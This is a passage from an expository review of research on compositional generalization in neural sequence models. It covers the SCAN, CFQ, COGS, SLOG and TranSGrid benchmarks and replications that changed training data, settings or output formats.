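Lake and Baroni checked whether the decoder, which writes one action at a time, was missing correct sequences to which the network assigned a higher probability. In almost every error, the network assigned a higher probability to its own wrong output than to the correct one. They also tested whether the networks were merely stopping too early, by supplying the correct length. Whenever a network tried to end its output too soon, they ignored the stop symbol and took its next choice. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% for the architecture that did best on this test, so stopping too early was a large part of its problem. It was a small part for the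 network that did best across all the experiments, which rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%. Even with the length supplied, the first network's accuracy fell from about 96% on outputs of 24 actions to 23% on outputs of 48.

Most commands in this test required a network to interpret a clause that was absent from training, as well as produce a long output. A clause such as "jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so no training command could contain it. Eight of the 102 clauses are this long, and they occur in 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands.

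This may explain the sharp drop in the best overall network's accuracy between 25 and 26 actions, which the researchers found striking. According to the grammar, 328 of the 336 test commands with 24 actions consist entirely of clauses seen in training, and none of those with 26 actions do. Every test command made up of familiar clauses has eight or nine words, and the network succeeded only on commands of those lengths. Its accuracy of 13.8% is also below the 19.8% that a phrase-book learner would get. The GRU reached 60.2% when the length was supplied, well above 19.8%, so it must have translated many unfamiliar clauses correctly.

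### One primitive seen only by itself

The third experiment is the full-sized version of the structured split on the grid. The networks trained on "jump" by itself and on all commands without "jump", and then had to carry out every longer command containing "jump". A second version did the same with "turn left". To make sure the networks learned the isolated command, the researchers repeated it until it made up about 10% of all presentations. The "jump" training file distributed by TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, has 14,670 lines, of which 1,467 are copies of "jump".

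The best architecture got 90.3% of the "turn left" commands right, but only 1.2% of the "jump" commands. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that a network trained without longer "turn left" commands still gets plenty of practice with the action LTURN, because commands like "walk left" and "look around left" also require it. JUMP, in contrast, occurs in training only as the whole output of a one-word command, so the network has no example of JUMP before or after another action.

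The "turn left" version also holds out much less than the "jump" version. It affects only "turn left", "turn left twice" and "turn left thrice", while "turn opposite left" and "turn around left" stay in training. The correct output for "turn left twice", LTURN LTURN, therefore still appears in training as the output for "turn opposite left". The "jump" version affects 21 clauses, and the only one of their outputs that appears in training is that of "jump" itself.

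The network's internal representations fit this explanation. The encoder summarizes each command as a list of numbers, and two such lists can be compared by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the "jump" experiment, the training commands nearest to "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), while the nearest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. "Run twice" was close to "look twice" (0.72), but the nearest neighbour of "jump twice" was "walk and walk" (0.19). The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump twice". When "jump" occurred in longer training commands, as in the random split, its neighbours were similar to those of "run".

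The networks also failed on commands that joined an unmodified "jump" to another clause, as in "jump and run". The test set has 326 of these among its 7,706 commands, and a phrase-book learner would get all of them right. In a typical run, the best overall network got two right: "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice".

Even the network that did well on "turn left" made odd mistakes. All 45 errors in a typical run were on commands that joined another clause to "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", which a learner that knew the rules would find easier.

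Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, give a further reason not to read too much into success on "turn left". They cut the connection that feeds a decoder its own previous output. A simple recurrent network with attention still scored 100% on the random split and 92.0% on "turn left", compared with 81.1% on "turn left" for the intact version. They argue that this works because a network can translate SCAN commands by moving through the input phrase by phrase, with some counting for repetitions. When they reversed the task, so that the network had to recover the command from the actions, the version without the connection fell to 61.1% on the random split and 18.6% on "turn left".

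### Adding a few "jump" commands

Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the "jump" test can seem unfair to the network, because nothing in its training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They suspected that people would manage anyway, but did not test this. An English speaker also already knows that "jump" is a verb, while to a network trained from scratch it is an arbitrary symbol.

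Lake and Baroni therefore added some longer "jump" commands to the training set and tested on the others. The architecture that had done best on "jump" got 38.3% of the remaining commands right with eight added commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. In the 2017 draft of the paper, they had instead used the best overall network, which got 4.1% right with four added commands, 15.3% with eight, and 89.9% with 32.

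The networks generalized widely from very little data, since 32 commands are about 0.4% of those that contain "jump". But a learner that already had rules for "twice" and "around left" should get everything right as soon as it had enough evidence to classify "jump" as a verb. The gradual rise in accuracy suggests that the networks were instead accumulating evidence about particular patterns. Lake and Baroni interpret it the same way.

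In the follow-up *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) conceded that the "jump" failure was arguably less about composition than about learning a useful representation of a new word. They designed splits in which every word was thoroughly familiar, and reused the best overall network. When training left out only commands with "jump around right" and included "around right" with the other verbs, the network's accuracy on the omitted commands was 98.43%. When training left out "around right" with every verb, accuracy was 2.46%, although the network had trained on "around left" and on "right" in many other phrases.

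When training included just one other verb with "around right", the network was almost perfect on "jump around right". But including that verb added about 1,100 training commands. With only 64 of them, the network's accuracy was about 70%, and it peaked at 512. The network therefore failed on "jump" in the original experiment not only because the word was unfamiliar.

### A new adjective in French

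The 2018 paper closes with a small experiment on translation from English to French. Lake and Baroni trained an LSTM with attention on 10,000 short sentence pairs that began with phrases such as "I am" and "they are". They invented the adjective "daxy" and added 1,000 copies of the sentence "I am daxy", translated as "je suis daxiste". They tested the network on eight new sentences, including "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". It translated only one correctly, "he is daxy".

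For comparison, the network translated all eight sentences correctly when "tired" replaced "daxy". Only one of those eight had occurred in training, so the network was mostly recombining what it had learned, but it had seen "tired" in 80 different constructions. Repetition did not make up for the lack of variety, since the result for "daxy" was the same with 100 copies as with 1,000. This resembles the contrast between the random split and "jump", but in natural language.

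However, eight sentences with one made-up word are weak evidence, and the researchers called the experiment a proof of concept. Bastings and colleagues repeated it with a different training procedure and got 70.8% of the sentences right. Larger studies are needed to determine whether results on SCAN carry over to translation more generally.

### What failed

These networks could recombine parts when the training data covered those parts densely. In the random split, they handled thousands of new pairs of clauses, which Lake and Baroni stressed was an important positive result. They failed when a part appeared in only a few of its roles in the training data and they had to infer the rest from the behaviour of similar parts.

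In 1994, the philosopher Robert Hadley distinguished weak from strong systematicity. A weakly systematic learner can process new combinations of words as long as each word has already occurred in the same grammatical position in training. A strongly systematic learner can also process words in positions where they have never occurred. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, suspect that SCAN's random split tests only the weak form, while the "jump" split is meant to test the strong form, except for nested clauses. On that reading, the 2018 networks passed a test of weak systematicity but failed one of strong systematicity.

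Lake and Baroni considered the objection that the failures only confirm a basic principle of statistics, that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They replied that the two distributions look different only at the level of word sequences. A learner with the rule "translate x, then translate it again" for "x twice" would find nothing unusual about "jump twice", and the training data illustrate this rule with many other phrases. As on the grid, a rule with an exception for "jump" fits the data equally well, so choosing the simpler rule requires an inductive bias that the networks lacked.

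The scores alone do not show why the networks failed. Vegner and colleagues point out that a network can fail a well-designed test either because it lacks systematic representations or because another part of the network fails to use the ones it has. For "jump", the cosines fit the first explanation better. The rise from 20.8% to 60.2% on longer outputs is closer to the second, because one design had learned much more than its ordinary output showed.

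### Larger and pretrained models

The search covered a broad range of recurrent networks but no other kind. The networks had at most two layers of 400 units, and the researchers trained each one only on the task at hand, for the same fixed number of presentations. Poor scores under these conditions do not show what neural networks in general can learn. Later systems have done far better on SCAN, including one in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) that trained on randomly generated grammars and reached 99.59%.

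The design also cannot separate the effects of a network's size and its earlier training. A pretrained model that succeeds on "jump" may have learned a general rule, or it may just have had the dense training coverage that the 2018 networks lacked.

Pretraining does not make every SCAN split easy, though. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* tested two language models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, after further training on SCAN. Depending on the model and the training method, they got between 12% and 23% of the longer outputs right, about the same as the small networks of 2018. On "turn left" they got between 69% and 79%, less than the small GRU's 90.3%. The researchers chose these two splits because earlier work had found them harder, and they did not report results for "jump". The order of difficulty may therefore have changed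 since 2018, which would make sense if pretraining had already taught the models that "jump" behaves like "walk". Researchers later built splits that control how far the test departs from training, which allow a more precise comparison.

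## Controlled experiments that vary how far the test departs from training

The "jump" split on SCAN changes two things between training and test. "Jump" appears with words that never accompanied it in training, and it becomes far more common, going from one of 13,204 distinct training commands to every test command. Either change could lower a network's score. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) found a way to measure the two changes separately and build splits in which only the first is large. They applied it to SCAN and to Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a new collection of questions, mostly about films.

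### Atoms, compounds and divergence

CFQ has 239,357 English questions, such as "Did Dianna Rhodes's spouse produce Soldier Blue?" Each comes with a query that finds the answer in Freebase, a public database. The network must translate the question into this query, which is written in SPARQL, a formal language for searching databases. Placeholders such as M0 and M1 stand in for the names, so the network doesn't have to recognize any people or films.

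A program generated each question and its query by applying rules from a set of 443. Each rule is an atom, and several rules applied together form a compound. Roughly, the verb "produced" and the pattern "Who did something to this film?" are atoms, and "Who produced this film?" is a compound. In a good compositional split, the training and test sets contain the same atoms in similar proportions but very different compounds.

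Keysers and colleagues measure the overlap between the two sets with the Chernoff coefficient:

C = Σ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in the training set, qₖ is its share in the test set, and α is a number between 0 and 1. C is 1 when all the shares match and 0 when the sets have nothing in common. The divergence is 1 − C.

For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the training and test sets alike, so the divergence is low only if atoms occur in similar proportions in both. For compounds, α is 0.1, because whether a compound occurred in training matters more than how often it did. A positive share raised to a power near zero is close to 1, while zero stays zero. As α approaches zero, the compound divergence therefore approaches the share of the test set made up of compounds absent from training.

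A made-up split with four commands shows the difference:

| | walk twice | jump left | walk left | jump twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Training set B | 49% | 49% | 1% | 1% |
| Test set | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The atoms are the four words, and each makes up a quarter of the words in all three sets. The atom divergence is therefore 1 − 4 × (0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5) = 0 for both training sets. With training set A, half of the test commands are new compounds, and the compound divergence is 1 − 2 × (0.5^0.1 × 0.25^0.9) = 0.46. Training set B includes only a few examples of the two compounds missing from A, but they lower the compound divergence to 0.10. If α were 0.5 for compounds too, the divergence would fall only from 0.29 with A to 0.20 with B, even though a learner trained on B would have seen every compound and would have a much easier task.

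The structured split on the 16-command grid looks worse by this measure. If each command counts as one verb and one form (alone, twice, thrice or left), "jump" accounts for 1 of the 26 atoms in training and 3 of the 6 in the test, and the atom divergence is 0.45. Keysers and colleagues measured 0.08 for the full "jump" split on SCAN and allowed at most 0.02 in their own splits.

Real compounds overlap, because a small one is often part of a larger one. To avoid counting the same difference twice, the researchers gave little weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside one particular larger compound.

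Compound divergence distinguishes these splits because it compares the parts of the questions. The total variation distance between whole questions is 1 for both a random split and the hardest split, because every question in CFQ is distinct and the training and test sets therefore share none.

To build each split, a program started with two empty sets and added one example at a time, choosing each to keep both divergences near their targets. The targets for compound divergence ranged from zero to the highest value the program could reach, in steps of 0.1, with at least three splits at each step. Every CFQ split had about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions, and every SCAN split had about 8,000 training commands and 1,000 test commands.

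### Accuracy on CFQ and SCAN

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch: an LSTM with attention, a Transformer, and a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They chose the settings on a random split of CFQ and kept them for everything else. The table gives average exact-match accuracy at the two ends of the range:

| Network | CFQ, random split (divergence 0) | CFQ, hardest splits (about 0.70) | SCAN, random split (0.05) | SCAN, hardest splits (about 0.74) |
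|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Between these two extremes, accuracy fell as compound divergence rose, for all three networks and on both datasets. On SCAN, it stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2. On CFQ, there was no such range, which the researchers relate to CFQ's greater complexity, since SCAN needs only 38 rules.

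Across the CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy. Test questions in the hardest splits also tend to be longer than the training questions, but differences in length accounted for only 11% to 22% of the variation. Length still has some effect of its own. When the researchers split CFQ by output length, the networks did worse than the split's compound divergence of 0.18 would predict.

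The errors show which familiar parts the networks could not recombine. Every network failed the question "What sibling of M0 was M1's parent?" in every run. The training set contained "sibling of" a named person 2,331 times and a named person's "parent" 1,222 times, but never "what sibling". A network instead produced a query meaning "What sibling of M0 was a sibling of M1's parent?" Another question asked whether a male film director edited and directed two films, which requires four facts about who did what, and the network left one out. Training had included 1,432 questions of this kind with two joined verbs and 909 with two joined objects, but none with both.

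Compound divergence doesn't fully determine how hard a split is. The three hardest CFQ splits have almost the same compound divergence (0.694, 0.713 and 0.704), but the networks' scores on them differed widely. The networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first split and averaged between 15% and 19% across all three, so they must have averaged about 10% or less on the other two. Researchers who used only one of these splits could have considerably overestimated or underestimated how well the networks generalize.

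The networks also had no pretraining, which later studies added. On CFQ, the gains from more data from the same distribution seemed to flatten out at about 80,000 training questions, though later experiments used larger training sets.

### COGS: new words and new structures

Kim and Linzen (2020) object that a CFQ split may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. A program chooses which compounds to separate, so a low score doesn't show which ability is missing. Their own test, COGS, covers 21 types of generalization, with 1,000 test sentences for each. It isolates particular differences between training and test rather than grading the distance between them.

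In COGS, a network translates an English sentence into a logical form, a formula that states who did what to whom. For example, "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The numbers give each word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk marks a noun with "the". The formula means that x₁ is a hedgehog, x₄ is the cake, and x₂ is an eating event in which x₁ eats (the agent) and x₄ is eaten (the theme).

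The 21 types fall into five groups:

| What is new in the test | Types | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grammatical role of a word | 9 | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| The construction a verb appears in | 6 | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
| The part a noun plays in the event | 3 | The cobra helped a dog. | The cobra froze. |
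| The position of a phrase with a modifier | 1 | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| The depth of nesting | 2 | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. |

The first three groups contain 18 types of lexical generalization, in which a word appears in a structure that occurred in training with other words. The "jump" test is similar, and COGS also includes words, such as "shark", that appear in training only by themselves. The other three types are structural, meaning that the words are familiar but the sentence has a structure that never occurred in training. In the modifier type, for example, phrases such as "on the plate" follow only objects in training but follow subjects in the test.

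Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer and two kinds of LSTM on 24,155 examples. On new sentences from the training distribution, all three got between 96% and 99% right. Across the 21 types of generalization tested, the LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions got 16% right, and the other two networks got 32% and 35%.

Most of these correct answers came from lexical generalization, since the networks scored at or near zero on all three structural types. An overall score of 35% therefore corresponds to about 41% on the lexical types. Scores also varied much more between retrained copies of the same network on the generalization set, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points, than on the ordinary test set. D'Amour and colleagues expect this pattern from underspecification. However, the structural scores varied little, because nearly every copy failed.

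The lexical types also change how common a word is, which accounts for part of the networks' failure on them. Many of the key words occurred in just one training example but in every test sentence of their type. When Kim and Linzen raised the number of examples per word from one to 100, all three networks improved significantly on the lexical types. A Transformer with five times as many parameters did no better than the original.

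Rarity cannot explain the structural failures, but length might explain some of them. Training sentences had at most two levels of nesting, while test sentences had between three and twelve, so their logical forms were longer. In 90.3% of the errors on nesting, the network ended its output too early. Kim and Linzen therefore looked at long outputs in the ordinary test set, where the structure was familiar. The LSTMs got 68% of these right and the Transformer 13%. On deeper nesting of phrases such as "in the bottle on the table", the LSTM that reads in one direction got 2% right, and the other two networks got almost none. Nesting was clearly a problem for the LSTMs in addition to length, but length alone could account for much of the Transformer's failure.

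People also struggle with twelve levels of nesting, so perfect accuracy may be too much to expect. But they can understand three to five levels of the kinds of nesting in COGS, and at those depths the best of the three networks got only 3% right. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of the logical form's format also strongly affect the scores.

The overall COGS score is a poor guide to structural generalization because 18 of the 21 generalization types are lexical. A network that got all of those right and every structural type wrong would still score 86%. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalization as learning to fill fixed templates. A higher COGS score may therefore reflect better template-filling and no progress on structure.

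### SLOG: seventeen kinds of new structure

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extended the COGS approach with 17 types of structural generalization. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), six concern the depth of nesting, four concern the position of modifiers, and six concern questions with words such as "who" and "what". The remaining type concerns which noun a relative clause leaves out. For example, in "the cake that Emma ate", the clause "that Emma ate" leaves out the thing eaten.

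SLOG also distinguishes kinds of nesting that COGS does not cover. In "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", each new clause comes at the end of the previous one. In "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped", the clauses sit inside one another, and a reader must keep several unfinished clauses in mind. Progress on this harder kind has been modest. For example, *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports that two versions of its extra pretraining raised the language model T5's score by 8 and 14 percentage points on such sentences with five or more levels.

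*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) reports an overall accuracy of 67.3% for a network that repeatedly updates its representation of a sentence through local steps. AM-Parser, an earlier system that uses hand-written rules for combining meanings, scored 70.8%. The difference is smaller than AM-Parser's 4.3-point variation between runs, so a network can learn most of what those rules provide. But both systems are specialized for this kind of task, and both failed on about three in ten sentences.

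### TranSGrid: finding a combination

In SCAN, COGS and the string-editing language of Hupkes and colleagues, the input names the operations to carry out. Given "jump around right twice", for example, a network only has to translate the instruction into actions. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) built TranSGrid, a test in which the network has to find the operations itself.

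Each problem shows two 6 × 6 boards of digits, and the network has to write a sequence of moves that turns the first board into the second. There are ten kinds of move, which give 86 distinct moves when applied at different places on the board. Some shift a row or column by one cell, and the digit pushed off one end reappears at the other. Others swap neighbouring rows or columns, or rotate a 2 × 2 block by a quarter turn. A program carries out the network's moves, and any sequence that produces the second board counts as correct.

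The researchers trained seven Transformers, with 1 million to 88 million parameters, on 30 million problems. To make each problem, they filled a board at random and applied one to nine random moves to get the second board. They made an ordinary held-out test set of 4,800 problems in the same way, but with up to 12 moves.

The TranSGrid set also has 4,800 problems with up to 12 moves, but three quarters of them contain one to three special programs. Each program is a series of three to five moves whose effects largely cancel, so that only two to five digits end up in new places. For instance, one program swaps two neighbouring digits by rotating a block, shifting a column and a row, and then reversing both shifts. These problems look very different from the training data. A single random move changes about 7 of the 36 digits on average, and five random moves change about 21, while a five-move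 program may change only two. A network that has learned to associate small differences between boards with short solutions will therefore make mistakes on these problems.

The largest network solved the following shares of each set when it wrote its single most probable next symbol at every step:

| Problems | Moves in the reference solution | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | 1–12 | 79.6% |
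| Development set, generated like the training data | 1–9 | 97.7% |
| All of TranSGrid | 1–12 | 55.3% |
| Easiest third | 1–4 | 95.9% |
| Middle third | 5–8 | 54.3% |
| Hardest third | 9–12 | 15.8% |
| TranSGrid with separated moves | 1–12 | 78.4% |
| TranSGrid with only the last move missing | 1–12 | 65.3% |

The difference between 79.6% and 55.3% understates the effect of the special programs, because a quarter of the problems in each set need more moves than any training problem, which lowers both scores. Length also adds to the difficulty of the hardest third of TranSGrid, where 1,200 of the 1,600 problems exceed the training length.

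Problems with five to eight moves allow a fairer comparison. The network solved 54.3% of these in TranSGrid. On the development set, which has 300 problems of each length from one to nine moves, it failed on only 62 of 2,700. Even if all 62 failures were on problems with five to eight moves, it would have solved about 95% of them. The gap at these lengths is therefore at least 40 percentage points, and it cannot be explained by problems being longer than those in training. Qi and colleagues found such a gap within the training lengths for all seven networks.

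The programs may not have been new to the networks, because the training problems used random moves and the programs could occur in them by chance. Given how the researchers sampled the moves, one of the three-move programs should appear as an unbroken run about 175 times in the 30 million training problems, while one of the five-move programs should appear less than once. The test therefore differs from training mostly because rare combinations appear far more often, rather than because it uses combinations that could not occur in training. This is a mixed case under the strict definition of compositional generalization.

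### Removing two difficulties separately

Qi and colleagues then changed TranSGrid in two ways to see what made it hard. First, they rebuilt the problems with up to nine moves so that the moves affected separate parts of the board and no longer interfered. They kept the number of problems of each length the same. The largest network now solved 78.4% of all the problems, almost as many as on the held-out test set. It can have solved at most 252 of the longer problems, which did not change, so it must have solved at least 97% of the rebuilt ones. Interference between moves therefore accounts for nearly all of the difficulty within the training lengths.

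In the other variant, the researchers supplied every move of the reference solution except the last. This raised the largest network's score only from 55.3% to 65.3%, still well below its 79.6% on the held-out test set. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of the network's eight best attempts worked, it scored 78.4%, close to its 80.2% on the held-out set by the same measure. But eight attempts are generous when only one of 86 possible moves is missing, so this variant is weaker evidence than the first.

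Qi and colleagues conclude that older tests leave out two parts of systematic generalization: learning how operations interact, and working out which operations lead to a goal. Translating every SCAN command correctly therefore shows that a network can follow new instructions, but not that it can find a new combination of operations without being given it.

Failures on the older tests are easier to interpret for the same reason. Lake and Baroni's networks had the complete instructions for "jump twice", and the two words do not interfere with each other, so neither missing instructions nor interference can explain their failure. On TranSGrid, a network might have learned exactly what each move does and still fail, because it has to write a solution without trying out moves. The failure might therefore be in search rather than composition. A test that combines several demands is more comprehensive,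 but testers can identify the cause of a failure only by removing the demands one at a time.

### Why one split is not enough

The SCAN results of Keysers and colleagues show how much a conclusion about a network can depend on how the data is split. At a compound divergence of 0.2, a Transformer would have seemed to have almost mastered SCAN. At 0.74, the same design with the same amount of training data would have seemed to have learned almost nothing about how commands combine. The decline between these scores suggests that these networks generalize to new combinations that resemble familiar ones and do worse as the resemblance weakens. A learner with the general rules would score close to 100% across the whole range.

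A single low score could be due to the amount of data, the frequency of the atoms or the length of the solutions. With a series of splits, the tester can also rule out any of these explanations by holding that factor fixed.

However, this approach requires a complete list of the rules behind every example. Keysers and colleagues had one because they wrote the program that generated the questions. They thought it would be hard to consistently annotate an existing collection of questions that people had reworded. Outsiders cannot compute the divergence for a language model pretrained on private text. Testers also have some choice in what counts as an atom, and a different list of atoms would give different divergences for the same split.

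## Replications that changed the training data, the settings or the scoring

A low score on a structured split can come from a weakness in the network or from a feature of the test. To find out which, researchers repeated the SCAN, COGS and CFQ experiments with different training data, training settings, output formats and scoring rules. Some of the best-known failures disappeared, while others hardly changed.

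### More verbs in SCAN

The "jump" split gives a network only three other verbs to learn from. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", that follow the same grammar. "Jump" still occurred in training only by itself, the 7,706 test commands stayed the same, and the training set was no larger than the original. As the number of verbs grew, the accuracy of Transformers and LSTMs trained from scratch rose from near zero to nearly perfect. In a harder version, training included 100 ordinary verbs and ten that occurred only by themselves. The best Transformer got 94.5% of the commands with those ten verbs right.

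The likely reason is that more verbs make it harder to treat each verb as a separate case. The original training set contains all 13,203 commands that SCAN's grammar allows without "jump", so a network can fit it by learning separately what "twice" does to "walk", "look" and "run". With 100 verbs, the grammar allows about nine million such commands, and a training set of the same size contains about one in 700 of them. A network would have to either learn a hundred versions of "twice" from few examples of each, or learn one version that works for every verb.

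The networks' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, fit this explanation. As Patel and colleagues added verbs, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs, which makes the network more likely to apply the same rules to "jump". They did not investigate why the embeddings moved.

The extra verbs have to appear in enough different commands. Networks struggled with a training set in which 10% of the verbs appeared in 500 longer commands each, 30% in ten each, and the rest in one each. A Transformer did well with only 2,000 training commands when there were many verbs and the commands were spread evenly among them.

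This version still tests whether a network can use "jump" in new combinations, because no training command shows "jump" with a modifier. A network that succeeds must have an inductive bias against treating "jump" as an exception, which refutes the view that standard networks have no such bias. But it doesn't test whether a network can generalize from only three verbs, as Lake and Baroni's networks had to, and on that task the original result stands. Patel and colleagues agree that standard networks have a weaker bias than specialised designs, and cite evidence that people can generalize from so little data, in one task from only 14 training examples.

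They also found that much of the difficulty lies in the output. When they kept the original three verbs but made WALK the correct action for "jump", a Transformer was almost perfect. The word "jump" was as rare as before, but the training data had many examples of WALK combined with other actions. This supports Lake and Baroni's explanation of why "turn left" was so much easier than "jump".

### When to stop training

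Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, kept the same data but changed the settings. They suspected that earlier Transformers had done badly partly because researchers had copied the settings from machine translation. Better settings raised a Transformer's accuracy on the COGS generalization set from 35% to 81%.

The largest single gain came from training for longer. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, a common safeguard against memorization that ends training when the network stops improving on a validation set held out from the training distribution. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original COGS code and changed nothing else, accuracy on new combinations rose from 35% to 65%.

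Early stopping hid this ability because the validation set contained no new combinations. Validation accuracy soon reached almost 100%, while accuracy on new combinations kept rising. In some runs, the network that early stopping would have selected was less than half as accurate on new combinations as it became with further training. The functions f and g on the 16-command grid illustrate how this can happen. They agree on every training command, so a network could change from g to f without any change in its validation score.

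Early stopping also made the results erratic. Changing only the random starting values in the original code reduced accuracy to 2.5% in one case.

A validation set of new combinations would help only if researchers used it to measure accuracy. Many instead monitor the loss used for training, which depends on the probability the network gives to the correct output. On both COGS and CFQ, this loss rose on new combinations even as accuracy improved, because the network became more confident in its remaining errors. Stopping training when the loss rose would therefore have produced a less accurate network.

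The relative size of the word embeddings and the position codes added to them also had a large effect, since the larger can obscure the smaller. Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of scaling them. All three gave 100% accuracy on the COGS validation set, but accuracy on the generalization set was between 62% and 80%.

Training a Transformer for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25 improved its accuracy on the string-editing language of Hupkes and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 72% to 87% on the four held-out pairs of functions and from 50% to 65% on longer commands. A Universal Transformer with a different kind of position encoding reached 96% on the held-out pairs and 85% on longer commands.

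The best scores may be slightly too high, because the datasets had no separate validation sets for new combinations and the researchers analysed their settings on the test sets. This doesn't affect the rise to 65% on COGS, which didn't depend on choosing settings this way. A more serious limitation is that the improvement on COGS was entirely lexical. According to a comparison in *ReCOGS*, the improved Transformer got 95% of the lexical cases right and none of the structural ones.

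### Position codes and longer outputs

Relative position codes help a Transformer avoid stopping too early on SCAN. An ordinary Transformer gives each position an absolute code, such as one for the 30th symbol. If no training output has more than 22 actions, the network never learns what to do at position 30, and it may learn that outputs always end by position 22. A relative code instead represents the distance between two symbols, and most distances in a long output also occur in short ones.

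Csordás and colleagues tested several limits on the length of training outputs. With a limit of 26 actions, Universal Transformers with absolute position codes got 21% of the longer commands right, and those with relative position codes got 100%. With the original limit of 22, the models with relative codes got only 20%.

SCAN's grammar explains why four more actions make so much difference. With a limit of 22 actions, the eight clauses that take 24 actions never occur in training, and only 19.8% of the test commands contain none of them. With a limit of 24, each occurs in training only as a complete command, 12.5% of the test commands contain none of them, and the network scored 12%. With a limit of 25, training commands can combine them with a one-action clause such as "walk", and the score rises to 71%.

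The close match at 22 and 24 suggests that the networks handled long outputs well but failed whenever a clause was new or had occurred only alone. A clause that had occurred only alone is much like "jump". Csordás and colleagues likewise conclude that relative codes largely solve the stopping problem and that the remaining problem is composition.

Better settings made almost no difference on CFQ's hardest splits, where the average rose from 19% to 20%.

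### SCAN in reverse

Changing the task can also reverse the ranking of the networks. Bastings and colleagues found this with NACS, their version of SCAN in which the network has to recover the command from the actions.

Several commands can produce the same actions. For example, "turn around left" and "turn opposite left twice" both produce four left turns. Any command that translates back into the given actions therefore counts as correct in NACS. But the network has to keep track of what it has written, because it must continue with "and" if it began with the clause whose actions come first, and with "after" if it began with the other clause.

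The table shows accuracy when "turn left" occurs in training only by itself. "Cut" means that the decoder does not receive its own previous output.

| Network | SCAN | NACS |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent, attention, cut | 92.0% | 18.6% |
| GRU, attention, cut | 90.8% | 16.9% |
| Simple recurrent, attention | 81.1% | 44.1% |
| GRU, attention | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| GRU, no attention | 53.4% | 47.5% |

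The two networks that did best on SCAN did worst on NACS. Ranking networks by SCAN alone would therefore have favoured designs that do poorly when later words depend on earlier ones, as they do in ordinary language. The GRU with attention also beat its cut version at translating between English and French, though only by about two points on a 100-point scale.

The networks still failed the "jump" test when the task was reversed. The best network got 12.5% right on SCAN and 0.3% on NACS. However, the training settings greatly affected how many extra examples the networks needed. With a single longer "jump" command in training, the GRU with attention got 58.2% of the other "jump" commands right on SCAN, compared with 0.1% for Lake and Baroni's best overall network. This weakens the evidence from the slow improvement Lake and Baroni observed. On NACS, the best network reached only 69.1% even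 with 32 extra commands.

### The format of the logical forms

COGS scores logical forms by exact match, although many formulas can express the same meaning. *ReCOGS* examines how much of models' failure on COGS is due to the particular format of its logical forms.

COGS writes each variable as three symbols: "x", an underscore and a number. The researchers removed the "x" and the underscore, which carry no information. This raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on sentences whose object was a name that had occurred in training only by itself. They suggest that the change made the frequencies of symbols in the training data more balanced. In the original format, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most common name, does so only 4,279 times. A network can therefore easily learn to write "x" where a name belongs.

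Because the numbers mark word positions, the long sentences used to test deep nesting require numbers that never occur in training. The researchers joined existing training examples end to end, which provided the larger numbers without adding any deeper nesting. Both LSTMs and Transformers then handled deeper nesting far better, surpassing the best published COGS results of 25% and 35% on the two kinds of nesting. Most of the original failure on nesting was therefore due to length.

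The third structural type, in which phrases such as "on the plate" modify a subject for the first time, was harder. Every ordinary sequence-to-sequence network in the paper's comparison had scored zero. Part of the reason is that objects come late in a sentence, so these phrases had occurred only with high numbers. The researchers moved some objects to the front of the sentence and inserted "um" at random places. This changed the numbers but still kept the phrases out of subjects. A Transformer's accuracy rose to 20.5% and an LSTM's to 8.7%.

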